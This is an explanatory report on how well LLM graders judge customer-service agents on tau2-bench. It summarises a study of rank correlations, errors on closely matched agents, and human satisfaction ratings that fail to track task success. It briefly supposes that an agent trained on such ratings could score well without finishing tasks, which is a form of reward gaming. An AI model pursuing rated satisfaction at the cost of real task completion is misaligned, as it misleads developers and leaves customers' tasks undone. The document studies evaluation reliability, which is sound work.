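These errors are much more common in some settings than in others, so a validation result can depend heavily on where a developer collects it. Without added safeguards, agents committed prematurely in 19.3% of airline episodes and 0.8% of retail episodes. A grader that passed nearly all of these errors would lose little measured accuracy in retail but much more in the airline setting, even though nobody had trained the agents to exploit it.

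The human labels also have limits. The two annotators were Im and a colleague, and they often disagreed about whether an agent had followed the policy. On that question, no automated method beat a rule that always answered "compliant".

### Good rankings overall and poor ones at the top

A grader can misjudge many individual conversations and still rank agents well, because averaging over conversations cancels some of its errors. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) tested this on 25 agents, built from 14 models at different settings. Four graders, which had access to the agent's actions and the customer's goal, scored about 3,700 conversations from tau2-bench. The paper then compared the resulting rankings with the agents' actual success rates.

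Across all 25 agents, the rank correlation was between 0.84 and 0.94, depending on the grader. Among the 11 most successful, it fell to between 0.25 and 0.51, and none of these values differed significantly from zero. The overall correlation is high largely because the agents' success rates varied so widely, from 28% to 87%.

Developers often have to choose between similar agents. When two agents' success rates differed by less than 10 points, the main grader, Claude Opus 4.8, preferred the less successful one 31% of the time (interval 12% to 50%), compared with 0.9% for wider differences. Some of these disagreements may come from chance variation in the success rates, which have standard errors of about three to four points among the stronger agents.

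Averaging the four graders' scores left the error at 31%, because the graders tended to misjudge the same pairs. Refusing to rank pairs whose scores were too close to distinguish reduced the error to about 15% on the remaining pairs, but fewer than half of the close pairs remained.

Bodhwani and colleagues also found that the human ratings used for validation can measure the wrong thing. Three people who did not know the outcomes rated 150 conversations for satisfaction. The agent had failed the customer's task in 57.5% of the 40 conversations they rated as satisfying, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample. Claude Opus 4.8's satisfaction ratings had a correlation of 0.85 with the human ratings. A developer could therefore validate a grader against human ratings and still not learn whether the agents complete their tasks.

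An agent that trained on such ratings would have little reason to finish its tasks. In one test, the researchers cut an agent off after six steps, too early for it to complete any task. Its average satisfaction rating was still the second highest of 12 versions of the same agent, though each average came from a small sample.

Bodhwani and colleagues recommend checking the grader against actual task success whenever the grader, the simulated customers or the pool of agents changes, and whenever the candidates are nearly equal. They also tried to correct the grader's scores using data from some agents or types of customer, but the corrections did not work for the others.
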